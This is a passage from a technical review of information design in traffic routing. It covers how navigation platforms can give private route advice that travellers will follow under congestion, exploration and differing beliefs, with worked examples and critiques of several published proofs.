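Congestion also makes it harder for travellers to settle into ignoring the advice. In the original example with D at 1.25 or more, suppose everyone ignores the first-best advice and takes the safe road. A traveller told "risky" knows that the risky road is in good condition and empty, so she follows the advice and crosses in almost no time. As others do the same, the crossing time rises, but only to 0.5 once everyone told to take the road does so.

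Cianfanelli and colleagues prove in general that when travel times rise with traffic, each policy leads to only one equilibrium pattern of traffic. So if obeying the advice is an equilibrium, every other equilibrium puts the same number of people on each road. Ambrogio, Cianfanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Equilibria of Heterogeneous Non-Atomic Routing Games with Private Information*, extend the analysis to roads that selfish travellers share with a centrally controlled fleet, such as delivery vans. The fleet's coordinator considers the delays its vehicles cause one another, but not those they cause everyone else. Under certain conditions on travel times, there is again exactly one equilibrium, so a platform that knows what information the travellers and the coordinator have can predict how both will respond to its advice.

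## What if the platform must learn about roads that also get congested?

The platform can reward a traveller for testing a road that gets congested. If the road turns out to be good, the platform can keep most other people away so that she can use it nearly alone on her next trip. This works only if she expects to return, and in Li and colleagues' two-road model each traveller makes only one trip.

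*Optimal dynamic information provision in traffic routing* (Meigs, Parise and colleagues, 2020) studies this kind of reward. A fixed number of travellers repeatedly choose between a safe and a risky road, and each wants to minimize her total cost over all her trips. The risky road costs each user θ times the number of people on it, where θ is low when the road is in good condition and high when it is in bad condition. When someone drives the risky road, both she and the platform learn θ. Travellers on the safe road see only how many others are with them and what the platform tells them.

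### Full, private and partial information

The simplest version has two rounds, and the road's condition stays the same in both. Under full information, everybody learns the explorer's finding before the second round. Under private information, only the explorer knows it. Under partial information, if the risky road is good, the platform tells some of the others to join her on it.

Meigs and colleagues assume that trying the risky road for the first time, even alone, has a higher cost on average than taking the safe road with everyone else. Under this assumption, they prove that at most one traveller explores the risky road in the first round, whatever the platform discloses, because a second explorer would double the cost for both.

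This example is an original calculation. Ten travellers each make two trips. The safe road costs each traveller 20, however many use it. The risky road costs each traveller 4 times the number of users if it is in good condition and 40 times that number if it is in bad condition, so three people on a good road each have a cost of 12. The road is good with probability 0.45. A traveller who tries the risky road alone on her first trip therefore has an expected cost of 0.45 × 4 + 0.55 × 40 = 23.8, which is 3.8 more than on the safe road.

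If the road is bad, she takes the safe road the second time and pays 20. If it is good, she pays 4k, where k is the number of people on it, including her. Her expected total is

23.8 + 0.45 × 4k + 0.55 × 20 = 34.8 + 1.8k,

and she explores only if this is no more than the 40 she would pay by staying on the safe road twice.

| Travellers on the risky road after good news | Explorer's expected total | Does she explore? | Expected total for all ten if she did |
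|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (private information) | 36.6 | Yes | 396.6 |
| 2 | 38.4 | Yes | 393.0 |
| 3 | 40.2 | No | 393.0 |
| 4 | 42.0 | No | 396.6 |
| 5 (full information) | 43.8 | No | 403.8 |

Under full information, travellers who hear that the road is good keep joining it until five people are on it and it costs as much as the safe one. (Four is also an equilibrium, since a fifth would gain nothing by joining, but the explorer's expected cost would still be 42.) The congestion cancels the whole benefit of the explorer's discovery, so nobody explores, and the total cost for the ten travellers is 400.

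With private information, the road gets tested but stays nearly empty afterwards. The platform does better by sending one other traveller, picked at random, to join the explorer if the news is good. The explorer's expected cost is then 38.4 and the group's total cost is 393.0, which is also the first best. Having three people on the road would be equally good for a planner who could give orders, but the explorer would refuse.

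The other travellers also follow the advice. Someone told to take the risky road in the second round knows that it is good and will cost her 8. Someone told to take the safe road thinks there is a 42 per cent chance that the risky road is good, because eight of the nine non-explorers would be told "safe" even if it were. Switching to the risky road would cost her 12 if it is good and 40 if it is bad, or 28.2 on average, so she takes the safe road.

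The explorer knows that she is exploring, and she still does better than the other nine travellers, whose expected cost is 39.4 each. In Theorem 9, by contrast, testers comply only because they can't tell that they are testers.

The platform can reward an explorer only up to a point, because the most it can give her is sole use of a good road. In the example, the first best includes a test if the chance of a good road is above 0.333, but no explorer will agree to test when the chance is below 0.385, even under private information. Between 0.385 and 0.417, she agrees only if she has the road to herself afterwards. The gap is much wider in Meigs and colleagues' own example, which has 40 travellers. There, the first best includes a test once the chance of a good road reaches 0.05, but no information scheme can produce one until it reaches 0.50.

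### Travellers who count cars

When trips continue forever and the risky road's condition keeps changing, travellers on the safe road can work out what the platform knows by watching the traffic. Meigs and colleagues show that this can prevent the platform from achieving the first best. In their version with infinitely many trips, the safe road has a fixed cost, and the first-best policy sends one traveller down the risky road after a bad report and several after a good one. A traveller on the safe road who sees the number on the risky road jump knows that the risky road was good the day before.

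Suppose the road in the ten-traveller example turns good and will stay good. The platform sends two people down it every day and leaves the other eight on the safe road. After one day, those eight have noticed that the other road is good, and they won't stay on the safe road because any of them could switch and pay 12 instead of 20.

Meigs and colleagues' remedy uses the one-day delay. On the first day after the road turns good, the other travellers don't yet know, so the platform sends the first-best number. From the second day, it sends more people if needed to make the road crowded enough that those told to take the safe road wouldn't gain by switching. Travellers already on the good road stay there. When the road turns bad, the platform goes back to sending one randomly chosen explorer a day.

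The platform also threatens to publish all its information from then on if anybody disobeys. Travellers would then crowd onto the risky road whenever it is good, until it is no better than the safe road. Meigs and colleagues point out that no worse punishment is possible, because a traveller can always take the safe road. The threat makes exploring worthwhile despite the worse trip that day, because a traveller who refuses loses her share in all the good days to come.

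They prove that travellers obey this scheme and that it costs less than full information. As travellers and the platform become very patient, its cost approaches the first-best cost. When the discount factor is at most one half, the best scheme in the class they consider is either this one or a close variant, which sends one more person on the first good day and one fewer on later ones. For discount factors between one half and one, they have no proof that the scheme is the best.

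These results cover a narrow range of roads, because the assumptions imply that a test after a bad report takes the explorer less than a sixth longer than the safe road. The threat to abandon the policy for good after any deviation also suits a small group better than a city, where one driver's wrong turn would end the policy within a morning. But if the platform ignored single deviations, drivers would have less reason to obey.

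### When today's traffic becomes tomorrow's delay

In Meigs and colleagues' model, congestion disappears at the end of each trip. Li and Duan (2024), in *Distributed Learning for Dynamic Congestion Games*, let it build up. A random number of travellers arrive in each period and choose between one safe road and M risky ones. Each makes one trip and considers only that trip. In the linear form that the proofs use, a risky road with delay ℓ and n new travellers has a delay in the next period of

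ℓ′ = α(ℓ + n),

where α measures how much traffic is left over. In good condition α is below 1 and the queue shrinks unless new arrivals replace it. In bad condition α is at least 1 and the queue grows. Nobody knows the long-run share of time that a road spends in bad condition, and the platform has to learn it.

Each traveller on a risky road sees hazards imperfectly, and the platform takes a majority vote of their reports, which is more accurate when more people report. A traveller's total loss is the delay ℓ, plus n for the people travelling with her, plus a penalty for error that falls as the number of people who reported in the previous period rises. Sending one more person down a road therefore improves later advice but lengthens later trips.

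Li and Duan prove that when the estimated chance of bad conditions on a risky road is above a threshold, too few selfish travellers take it, as in the model without congestion. Below the threshold, too many take it, because they ignore the congestion they leave for later travellers. With open data, travellers may also stop using a risky road altogether, and the platform's estimate then stays wrong. In one of their simulations, the estimate remains at 0.66 when the true long-run chance of bad conditions is 0.45, whereas under socially optimal routing it moves to the true value.

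Li and Duan state that the price of anarchy under open data is above 2. But the expression they derive approaches 2 from below as the platform becomes more patient, so they have shown only that the worst case is at least 2.

### Do recommendations really fail?

Li and Duan then argue that two existing ways of using information both have an unbounded price of anarchy in this model, which seems to contradict Theorem 9.

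In the first, called information hiding, the platform tells travellers nothing. Travellers rely on the long-run odds, and they may all take a road that happens to have an enormous queue. This agrees with what Li and colleagues found for a platform that withholds even its recommendation. It doesn't conflict with Theorem 9, because travellers there do hear a recommendation.

The second is deterministic recommendation, in which the platform works out how many people would take each road in the first best, privately tells each traveller which one to take, and hides everything else. Li and Duan include Theorem 9's mechanism in this category, and argue that travellers given such advice will behave as if they had heard nothing.

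Their proof assumes that a traveller who hears "take the risky road" infers only that the platform has sent at least one person there. When many people are travelling, that is nearly always true, so she learns almost nothing and relies on her prior odds.

She can infer more than that using Bayes' rule. She should weight each possible condition of the road by how many people the platform sends down it in that condition, just as she would if the road were congested and the platform already knew its condition. If the platform sends hundreds of people down the road when it is good and one person when it is bad, being told "risky" is very strong evidence that the road is good, even though the platform always sends somebody.

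An example made for this report shows how much this matters when the platform has to learn from its travellers. Each period, 1,000 people set out. The safe road costs 1. The risky road costs x when good and x + 2 when bad, where x is the share of travellers on it. The risky road's condition stays the same from one period to the next with probability 0.9, and a single traveller's report reveals it. After a good report, the first best is to send 400 people down the risky road, at an expected cost of 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6 each. After a bad report, it is to send one tester, at an expected cost of about 1.8.

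| | Chance that the last report was good | Expected cost of the risky road | Does she obey? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hears "risky", infers only that someone was sent | 50% | 1.20 | No |
| Hears "risky", uses Bayes' rule | 99.8% | 0.60 | Yes |
| Hears "safe", uses Bayes' rule | 38% | 1.35 | Yes |

Travellers who reason correctly follow the first-best advice, and the average trip costs 0.92. With open data, every trip would cost 1. A good report would draw 800 people to the road, raising its cost to 1, and nobody would test it again after the first bad report.

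Li and Duan's longer version, *Human-in-the-loop Learning for Dynamic Congestion Games* (2024), repeats the proof, including the same step. In it, the traveller also revises only her view of the road's long-run odds. But the advice depends on the road's present queue and the latest reports, so she would learn something about today's delay from it even if she already knew the long-run odds exactly.

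Li and Duan do weight each condition by the chance of hearing the advice elsewhere in both versions, when they prove that travellers follow random recommendations. The same calculation should be used when the platform picks a fixed number of people at random. If it picks exactly 400 of 1,000 people to hear "risky", each has a 40 per cent chance of hearing it, the same as if the platform tossed a weighted coin for each person.

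The conflict with Theorem 9 therefore comes from this step and not from the model, since the proof doesn't use leftover traffic or the accuracy of reports. The step would be valid in Theorem 9's own setting, where one person travels at a time and "somebody was sent to the risky road" means "I was sent there", but it fails when there are many travellers.

Correcting it doesn't extend Theorem 9 to congested roads, where travellers sometimes have good reason to refuse first-best advice. But the best advice they will accept is still never worse than open data. Its price of anarchy can therefore be unbounded only if open data's is too, and Li and Duan don't prove that open data's is unbounded.

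In their earlier paper, *When Congestion Games Meet Mobile Crowdsourcing*, the platform always recommends the first-best road. If it wants a traveller on the safe road and she would choose a risky one without information, it also shows her the current expected delays, but not its beliefs or the past reports. Li and Duan later group this design with deterministic recommendations, but their proof doesn't cover it because the proof assumes that the platform discloses only its recommendation. Showing the delays can warn a traveller off a slow road but can't persuade her to test a road that looks bad.

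### Hiding from one group and randomising for the other

Li and Duan's own proposal, CHAR, randomly splits each period's travellers into two groups. The platform tells the first group nothing, and they choose by the long-run odds. It randomly recommends a road to each member of the second group, naming a given risky road with probability p_L if the platform's belief that the road is bad is below the threshold, and p_H if it is above. The platform adjusts the group sizes each period to bring the number of travellers on each road close to the first best.

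For people to follow the random advice, Li and Duan require

F p_L ≥ (1 − F) p_H,

where F is the chance that the belief is below the threshold. This guarantees that a traveller who hears "risky" thinks the road is at least as likely to be on the good side of the threshold as on the bad side. They conclude that she will obey.

That doesn't follow, because she must also weigh her gain in one case against her loss in the other. A road that is probably good but might be terrible can be a poor choice. Li and Duan argue that the average saving below the threshold exceeds the average loss above it because costs are concave in the belief, meaning they rise more slowly as the belief rises. But concavity limits only how steeply the losses rise, not how far above the threshold the belief can be.

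Li and Duan's own illustration has a threshold of 0.3. Suppose that all beliefs from 0 to 1 are equally likely, and that the risky road's extra cost rises in a straight line, which satisfies their concavity condition, and is zero at 0.3. Beliefs on the good side reach only 0.3 below the threshold, while those on the bad side reach 0.7 above it, so the average loss is more than twice the average saving. Under their condition, the platform can set p_L at 2.3 times p_H, but a traveller would follow the advice only if p_L were at least 5.4 times p_H. Their argument about hiding makes the problem worse, because it relies on queues that can be arbitrarily long, while the saving from taking a good road can never exceed the cost of the safe one.

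The argument for the advice "safe" has a simpler gap. Li and Duan state that a traveller who hears it will think the risky road is probably on the bad side. Suppose F is 0.6 and p_L and p_H are both one half. Their condition holds, since 0.3 is more than 0.2, but the platform's advice is as random as a fair coin toss. A traveller who hears "safe" therefore still thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the risky road is on the good side, and by the proof's reasoning she should take it.

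A platform could fix both problems by choosing probabilities that satisfy the actual obedience conditions. It remains an open question whether it could then still steer traffic as close to the first best as Li and Duan claim, because their proof of the bound assumes that the platform can reach the right numbers.

It is also unclear why the platform needs a group that hears nothing. By the revelation principle, the platform could use only private recommendations to achieve whatever the split achieves, by telling each member of that group to take the road she would have chosen anyway.

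### Does the loss stay below a quarter?

Li and Duan's main result is that CHAR keeps the price of anarchy below 5/4 and that no information-based scheme can do better. When reporting errors cause no loss, their formula is 1 + 1/(2(M + 1)), where M is the number of risky roads. This gives 5/4 for one risky road, 7/6 for two, and less as M grows.

This limit comes from a case where the risky roads are so attractive that everyone wants to use them even when everyone else does. No message can persuade anyone to leave, just as no message could help in Pigou's example. A planner, however, would order some people onto the safe road to reduce congestion for the others.

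An original calculation uses 100 travellers, one risky road and one safe road. Suppose first that no traffic carries over. Each traveller's travel cost on the risky road equals the number of people on it, and on the safe road it is 100 plus the number of people there. All 100 take the risky road, for a total of 10,000. In the first best, 25 of them take the safe road, and the total is 8,750. The ratio of the two totals is 8/7, or about 1.14, which is below Li and Duan's figure.

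Now suppose that α is 0.9, so nine tenths of the delay carries over, and that the road is almost never in bad condition. If everybody uses it, the delay settles at 900, because 0.9 × (900 + 100) = 900, and each trip costs 1,000. If the safe road costs 1,000 plus 1 for each user, nobody gains by switching to it, whatever the platform discloses.

| | People on the risky road | Cost of each trip there | People on the safe road | Cost of each trip there | Total |
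|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any information scheme | 100 | 1,000 | 0 | – | 100,000 |
| First best in the long run | 55 | 550 | 45 | 1,045 | 77,275 |

For a very patient platform the ratio is 1.29, which is more than 5/4. It approaches 4/3, the ratio in Pigou's example, as α approaches 1. Li and Duan's proof does not capture this because it assumes the risky road has the same underlying delay in both cases. In their model, however, the delay depends on how many people used the road earlier, so the first best has a shorter queue as well as fewer people in it.

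The bound of 5/4 therefore doesn't hold in every case the model allows. The example exceeds it only slightly, and CHAR may still perform well on ordinary roads.

### The Beijing data

Li and Duan test CHAR on a trip from the Palace Museum in Beijing to the National Stadium, which many visitors make on public holidays. Three routes, made up of nine roads, connect the two places, and two of the routes share their first stretch. Baidu Map provided traffic levels at five-minute intervals. Li and Duan treat four of the roads as switching between good and bad conditions and the other five as steady. On average, 121 cars set out every five minutes.

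In the shorter paper, CHAR's long-run cost is less than 2 per cent above the first best. The cost is about 75 per cent above the first best when travellers see everything and choose selfishly, and about 125 per cent above it when they are told nothing. In the longer version, the corresponding figures are less than 5 per cent, about 90 per cent and 125 per cent.

Li and Duan used data to set the parameters, but they simulated the travellers. The results therefore show what would happen to costs if people behaved as the theory predicts, and give no evidence that real drivers would follow the advice. They fitted the switching probabilities to 432 traffic readings, which cover no more than 36 hours, and they themselves chose the formula for the cost of reporting errors.

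The comparison also omits the most relevant alternative to CHAR, ordinary private advice. "Hiding" here again means that travellers get no recommendation, so its loss of 125 per cent is not evidence about the mechanism in Theorem 9. Li and Duan didn't simulate first-best recommendations because they had already concluded that travellers would ignore them. The test supports using information selectively instead of publishing everything or nothing, but it gives no reason to prefer CHAR to ordinary private advice.

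### Commuters who remember

CHAR assumes that travellers think only about the current trip and have no observations of their own. Li and Duan (2024), in *To Optimize Human-in-the-loop Learning in Repeated Routing Games*, drop both assumptions. The same people travel every day and care about future trips as well as the current one. Those who took a risky road yesterday know what condition it was in, while the others can see how many people used it and infer from a rise in traffic that it was good, much as Meigs and colleagues' travellers do.

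Li and Duan write that an earlier mechanism for short-sighted travellers, apparently CHAR, "cannot work" in this setting, because the travellers here can infer the state of the system and exploit it. They also find that publishing everything and publishing nothing both have an unbounded price of anarchy here.

Their new mechanism gives random recommendations whose probabilities depend on each traveller's history, to account for what that person already knows. Someone who drove the risky road yesterday may face different odds from someone who didn't. With N risky roads, they put its price of anarchy at 1 + 1/(4N + 3) and prove that no other scheme without payments can do better. For one risky road this is 8/7, the same as in the calculation above without leftover traffic. The match makes sense because today's traffic doesn't add to tomorrow's delay in this model.

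Li and Duan prove interim individual rationality for travellers, which usually means that a person who knows her own private information expects to do at least as well by joining a scheme as by staying out. Obedience is a stronger requirement, since a commuter who is glad to have the app may still ignore it on a morning when its advice, combined with what she saw yesterday, suggests that another road is faster.

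## What if travellers have other information, other beliefs or another platform?

Theorem 9 assumes that travellers have no information beyond the platform's advice, agree with the platform about the odds, use a single platform and expect one another to comply. The theorem therefore excludes a commuter who learned something about the risky road by driving it yesterday. Each assumption can fail separately, and some failures weaken the result more than others.

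### One extra signal

The calculations in this section are original and use Li and colleagues' model. As in the earlier example where one trip reveals the road's condition, the risky road costs 1 when bad and 0 when good, and the safe road costs 0.4. After each bad trip, the platform recommends the safe road six times, then the risky one to test it. A traveller who is told to take the risky road believes it has a 0.202 chance of being bad, so she complies.

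Suppose she can also see the weather over the risky road. It looks bad with probability a when the road is bad, and with probability 1 − a when the road is good. If she hears "risky" and the weather looks bad, the chance that the road is bad becomes

0.202a / [0.202a + 0.798(1 − a)].

This exceeds 0.4, and she refuses, once a is above about 0.725, so weather that matches the road's condition three times in four is enough to make her disobey. Refusals also do the most harm when they come from testers, who see bad weather more often. With a = 0.75, testers see it 55 per cent of the time, while people sent down the road after a clear trip see it 30 per cent of the time. The platform can ask the next traveller to test instead, but that delays the test.

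The traveller gains little from all this. Refusing in bad weather saves her 0.032 on those trips, or about 0.005 per trip overall.

Remembering an earlier trip and knowing the time can have a similar effect. Suppose travellers set out every ten minutes, and one of them had a bad trip on the risky road earlier in the day. If she returns 70 minutes later and hears "risky", she knows that she is the tester, because six people have taken the safe road since. She expects a cost of 0.605 and refuses. Between 80 and 130 minutes after her bad trip, the same advice must mean that the previous traveller found the risky road clear, so she expects a cost of 0.1 and complies. At 140 minutes another test may be due, so her expected cost is 0.475 and she refuses again. By 210 minutes it is 0.392, just low enough for her to comply. A platform could make tests harder to predict by varying the wait before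 each one, but it would then run some too early or too late.

A traveller's memory can lead her to ignore only the advice "risky", because she would follow the advice "safe" even if she could see every report. But the weather gives her information about the road itself, so good weather is enough to make her ignore the advice "safe" if a is above about 0.815.

If the platform had the same weather data as travellers, it would make better choices but still couldn't hide the weather from them. Its advice would have to be worth following in each kind of weather separately.

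Tavafoghi and Teneketzis, in *Strategic Information Provision in Routing Games*, model drivers who make two trips on congested roads. The risky road's condition may change between trips, and the platform knows it each time. If drivers learn only from the platform's messages, the platform does as well as it would with drivers who learn nothing between trips. It does worse if drivers who take the risky road discover its condition, or if drivers can count the cars on their own road.

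The platform sometimes does best by giving up part of its advantage. When drivers can learn the risky road's condition by driving on it, Tavafoghi and Teneketzis find cases where the platform should promise to reveal everything before the second trip, so that nobody takes that road on the first trip just to learn its condition. When drivers can count cars, the platform sometimes does best by keeping the first day's traffic the same whatever the road's condition, so that drivers can't infer the condition from the count. These findings come from numerical simulations, so they show what can happen but not how often.

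### Travellers who disagree about the odds

Two travellers who receive the same advice and understand the platform's policy equally well may still disagree about whether to follow the advice if one thinks ice is common and the other thinks it is rare. In *Robust Information Design with Heterogeneous Beliefs in Bayesian Congestion Games*, Hu and Ferguson (2026) ask how much travellers' beliefs can differ before a policy stops working. In their model, the platform observes the condition of several parallel roads, whose travel times increase linearly with traffic.

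The platform starts from one set of odds, μ₀, for the possible conditions. Each traveller may hold different odds μ, as long as they lie within a distance δ of μ₀. A policy is robustly obedient if, for every such μ, every recommended road r and every alternative a,

Σ_θ μ(θ) E[f_r (C_a(f) − C_r(f)) | θ] ≥ 0,

where θ is the roads' condition, f_r is the share of travellers sent down road r and C_r(f) is its travel time. This is the earlier obedience condition for congested roads, applied to every permitted belief instead of one. If it holds, everybody complies, even if no two travellers agree.

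The left side is linear in μ, so the worst belief is easy to find. When δ is small and distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, the inequality requires the margin at μ₀ to be at least δ times a measure of how much the benefit of complying varies between conditions. Advice is therefore most fragile when following it is very good in one condition and very bad in another.

Hu and Ferguson prove that a robust policy always exists if the platform can recommend the selfish equilibrium for each condition. No traveller wants to leave that equilibrium in any condition, so the probabilities they assign to the conditions don't matter. If the platform has fewer options, even a slight difference in beliefs can make travellers refuse its advice. In Hu and Ferguson's example, the platform can only send everyone down road 1, which has a travel cost of 0 in the first condition and 2 in the second.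 Road 2 has a travel cost of 2 in the first and 1 in the second. Travellers who give the first condition a one-third chance are indifferent between the roads, and anyone who thinks it even slightly less likely refuses to take road 1.

In the congested example from earlier, the platform must give up some travel-time savings to ensure that travellers with different beliefs still follow its advice. The safe road takes 1, and the risky road takes x when good and x + 1.25 when bad, where x is the share of travellers on it. The platform puts the chance of each condition at one half. The first best sends half the travellers down the risky road when it is good and nobody when it is bad, but those told "safe" are only just willing to comply. Anyone slightly more optimistic about the risky road would switch to it. The table, based on an original calculation, gives the best policy that the most optimistic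 traveller will still follow.

| Highest chance of a good road that any traveller believes in | Share sent down the risky road when good | Average time at the platform's odds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.500 | 0.875 |
| 60% | 0.592 | 0.879 |
| 75% | 0.711 | 0.897 |
| 90% | 0.833 | 0.931 |
| 100% | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Moderate disagreement reduces the time saved only slightly here. But for its advice to work with every possible belief, the platform would have to send everyone down the risky road whenever it is good, which is the selfish equilibrium and saves no time. If the bad condition added 1.5 instead of 1.25, the first-best advice would work without adjustment for beliefs of up to 67 per cent.

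Hu and Ferguson prove that the lowest achievable cost never falls as δ rises. They also tested networks with five roads and five conditions, using randomly drawn travel times and giving the platform six ways to split the traffic. As δ rose, the extra cost of robustness grew and varied more between networks. On some networks, no policy remained robust beyond a certain δ. Robustness is a demanding standard, though, and many travellers might still have complied with a policy that failed it.

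Their travellers disagree only about the odds of each road condition. This doesn't cover drivers who misunderstand the platform's policy, for instance by overestimating how often it tests roads.

### Platforms with their own users

A second platform can disrupt the first one's plans even if neither leaks any information. Wang and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *Fragmented Obedient Equilibria in Routing Games*, study several platforms that share a road network. Each has a fixed group of users and aims to minimise the total travel time of those users alone.

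Users tolerate small losses. A policy is ε-obedient if, for every road r that platform k recommends and every alternative q,

E[C_r(f) − C_q(f) | platform k recommends r] ≤ ε.

When ε = 0, this is ordinary obedience. A positive ε might represent the effort of working out another route. In the weather example, a traveller with an ε of 0.05 would have followed the advice, because refusing saved her only 0.032.

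In a fragmented obedient equilibrium, every platform's policy is ε-obedient, and no platform can lower its own users' expected total time by switching to another ε-obedient policy while its rivals keep theirs. One platform's traffic changes the travel times that another platform's users face, so it changes which advice those users will accept.

Wang and Anastasopoulos prove that such an equilibrium exists if the sets of obedient policies satisfy a technical condition called lower hemicontinuity. Roughly, this means that if users would obey a platform's policy given its rivals' current behaviour, they would still obey some very similar policy after a slight change in that behaviour. Otherwise, a tiny change by one platform could remove another's best option. Because the proof assumes this condition, it doesn't guarantee an equilibrium on every network.

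They illustrate the model with a Braess network, a standard example in which adding a link slows selfish traffic. Each of the two main routes has one stretch that takes 0.75 and another whose travel time equals the share of travellers using it. A link that takes no time lets drivers combine the two congestible stretches and avoid both fixed ones. In the first best, half the travellers take each main route, nobody uses the link and every trip takes 1.25. A driver who switched to the link would take only 1, so selfish drivers switch until half of them use it and every trip takes 1.5.

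At ε = 0.05, the average trip takes about 1.43 whether there are two, four or eight equal platforms. A single platform serving everyone could do no better, so essentially all of the loss comes from users' unwillingness to comply. At ε = 0.25, users will accept the first-best advice, because using the link would save them exactly 0.25. Two platforms then come close to the first best, but four or eight don't.

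| Equal platforms, with ε = 0.25 or more | Share of travellers using the link | Average time | Excess over the first best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 1.25 | 0% |
| 4 | 20% | 1.32 | 5.6% |
| 8 | 33% | 1.389 | 11.1% |
| Very many | 50% | 1.50 | 20% |

The shares and the last row come from an original calculation, which also reproduces Wang and Anastasopoulos's times. With K equal platforms, each platform counts only 1/K of the delay that one more traveller causes on a congestible stretch. The platforms keep sending travellers over the link until the share on each such stretch reaches 0.75K/(K + 1). With very many platforms, each ignores nearly all the delay it causes, and traffic is as slow as if travellers had chosen their own routes.

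The loss with four or eight platforms remains even when users obey any instruction, so better persuasion can't remove it. Wang and Anastasopoulos caution that results from one network don't establish how costs generally depend on the number of platforms. Platforms that interact repeatedly might do better. Wang and Anastasopoulos cite work by Geffner, Karpas and Tennenholtz (2025) in which planners sustain efficient traffic by responding to one another's deviations.

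### Platforms that compete for users

Real users can switch apps. In *Strategic Information Platforms in Transportation Networks* (2019), Tavafoghi, Shetty and colleagues consider platforms that earn money from advertising, and so want as many users as possible, and platforms that charge a fee. They find that when several platforms compete, each does best by giving users all its information about the roads for free.

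A single driver cannot lose from better information, because she is too small to affect the traffic. If one app sends some of its users down a slower road to reduce congestion, a rival can attract them by showing which road is faster. The drivers who switch save time but add to the congestion that delays everybody.

A platform without rivals has more freedom. Tavafoghi and colleagues show that drivers are never worse off for joining it, provided they have an incentive to follow its advice. They suggest that it may try to maximise its users' advantage over non-users, since drivers might not bother with an app that helps only slightly. In one of their examples, the safe road gives each driver a benefit of 2 minus the share of drivers on it. The risky road gives either 1.25 or 3.25, with equal probability, minus the share on it. Calculated from their formulas, the average benefit is 1.688 under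 full disclosure and 1.758 in the first best. Within the family of policies they plot, the one that maximises the users' advantage gives 1.750. A monopolist with this aim would therefore achieve about 90 per cent of the possible gain over full disclosure, all of which competition would eliminate.

Tavafoghi and colleagues offer this as an economic reason why no navigation app withholds information to reduce congestion. But they assume that platforms already have information about road conditions, and the argument changes when platforms have to get it from their users.

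In the two-road example with a safe road at 0.4, a rival that obtained the hiding platform's data and published it could end the testing of the risky road. But if each platform has only its own users' reports, the rival that publishes everything soon has no recent reports from the risky road, because its users avoid it after the first bad trip. They end up at 0.4 per trip, while the hiding platform's users do better, at 0.310. Competition then favours the platform that hides its reports, as long as it can keep them from its rivals.

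*Value of Information in Bayesian Routing Games* (2018) models travellers who first subscribe to a traffic information service and then choose a route. It finds that when no traveller wants to change service, every service in use has the lowest expected travel cost. At that point, the number of subscribers to each service depends on all the services' signals and on how closely those signals agree.

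### When following is only one of the equilibria

Even if every traveller has the right beliefs, no outside information and only one app, an obedient policy may have a second equilibrium in which everybody ignores the advice. This happens in the two-road example with a safe road at 0.4. Economists call it partial implementation when at least one equilibrium produces the desired outcome, and full implementation when every equilibrium does.

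*Information Design and Full Implementation in Nonatomic Games* (Koessler, Scarsini and Tomala, 2025) gives an example in which the two differ. People decide whether to join a service. Staying out gives a payoff of 1. If a share y of people join, each of them gets the lower of 4y and 4 − 4y, so the service is worthless if nobody joins or if everyone does. The designer divides people into two equal groups and invites the first group, the second group or neither, each with probability 1/3.

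Someone who is invited expects half the population to join and a payoff of 2, so she accepts. Someone who isn't invited is indifferent between joining and staying out, because the service is equally likely to be empty or half full. If everyone follows the advice, the average payoff is 4/3. But if everyone stays out regardless of the advice, anyone who joins gets 0, so staying out is also an equilibrium, with a payoff of 1.

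Congestion removes this problem. Koessler and colleagues prove that when each person uses one resource, such as a single road, and its cost rises strictly with use, the designer can achieve any obedient outcome in every equilibrium, exactly or as closely as it likes, using only recommendations. The proof uses a potential, a single function whose slopes equal the payoffs from each action. Equilibria are the points where the potential is highest, and because the potential is strictly concave in this case, there is only one such point. When routes share stretches of road, or costs don't rise strictly, there may be several equilibria, but they all have the same expected total cost.

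Their second example concerns firms entering a market, but it is mathematically the same as a choice between a safe road that takes 1 and a risky road that takes x when good and x + 1 when bad, where x is the share of travellers on the risky road. If the risky road is bad a quarter of the time, the best obedient policy sends three quarters of travellers down it when it is good and one quarter when it is bad. The platform can do this by dividing travellers into four equal groups and randomly picking three to take the risky road when it is good, or one when it is bad. Every equilibrium of this scheme has an average time of 0.875, compared with 1 under any public message and 0.8125 in the first best.

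The theorem assumes that the designer knows the roads' condition from the start, so it doesn't cover a platform that has to explore to find out. In the two-road model, each person who follows the advice makes it more useful to the next person, much as each early member makes the service in the first example more attractive.

A small share of compliant travellers may be enough to escape the equilibrium in which everybody ignores the platform. In an original calculation for the example with a safe road at 0.4, a fixed share of travellers, spread randomly through the line, trust the platform and always comply, while the rest always take the safe road. The platform keeps the same policy and repeats its request until somebody tests the road. A sophisticated traveller who hears "risky" then expects a cost of 0.5 from following the advice if nobody else complies, 0.436 if 10 per cent do and 0.347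 if 30 per cent do. She breaks even with the safe road at about 17 per cent, and above that share she does better by following the advice even if all the remaining travellers ignore it. The threshold is this low because the road's condition lasts ten trips on average, so an occasional report stays useful for a while.

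## Do real travellers follow route advice?

In theory, travellers follow advice when they expect it to save them time and refuse it otherwise. In studies of real people, the share who follow route advice ranges from about a fifth to nearly nine tenths. A driver may take the recommended road because she has worked out that it is the better choice, or out of habit, trust in the app or a wish to help others. She may also refuse good advice because she doesn't know the road. To interpret these shares, we therefore need to know whether following the advice was in the traveller's own interest.

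### A routing game with obedient advice

Zhu and Savla (2022), in *An Experimental Study on Learning Correlated Equilibrium in Routing Games*, tested advice that was worth following. They analysed data from 33 undergraduates, who each chose among three routes on a computer 100 times. In each round, the computer drew one of five road conditions at random and privately recommended a route. It used the best policy that satisfies obedience, which cuts average travel time by about 13 per cent compared with travellers who know only the odds of each condition. The other travellers were simulated.

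Before choosing, participants saw the recommended route, the forecast times in each condition and a rating out of five, based on reviews of the advice. Afterwards they saw the actual times on all three routes and added their own reviews. The rating started each session at 2.5, and in the last session it rose to about 4.67. Overall, participants followed the advice about 87 per cent of the time.

This isn't strong evidence that participants used their own reasoning to decide to follow the advice. Zhu and Savla had told them to follow it with a likelihood proportional to its rating, which at a rating of 4.67 means 93 per cent of the time. Participants could earn a bonus for choosing as earlier participants had, but not for a fast trip. In a survey afterwards, 21 of the 33 said they had followed the advice whenever the rating was high enough, with an average cut-off of about 4.2. They were relying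 on other people's reviews instead of working out expected travel times.

The experiment also doesn't settle whether bad trips reduce compliance. Across all 3,300 rounds, Zhu and Savla found no good fit between the rating and the time lost by taking the recommended route instead of the fastest one. They found a moderate correlation only after discarding about half of the data. The review slider was preset to five, and 24 participants gave a five in at least half of their rounds.

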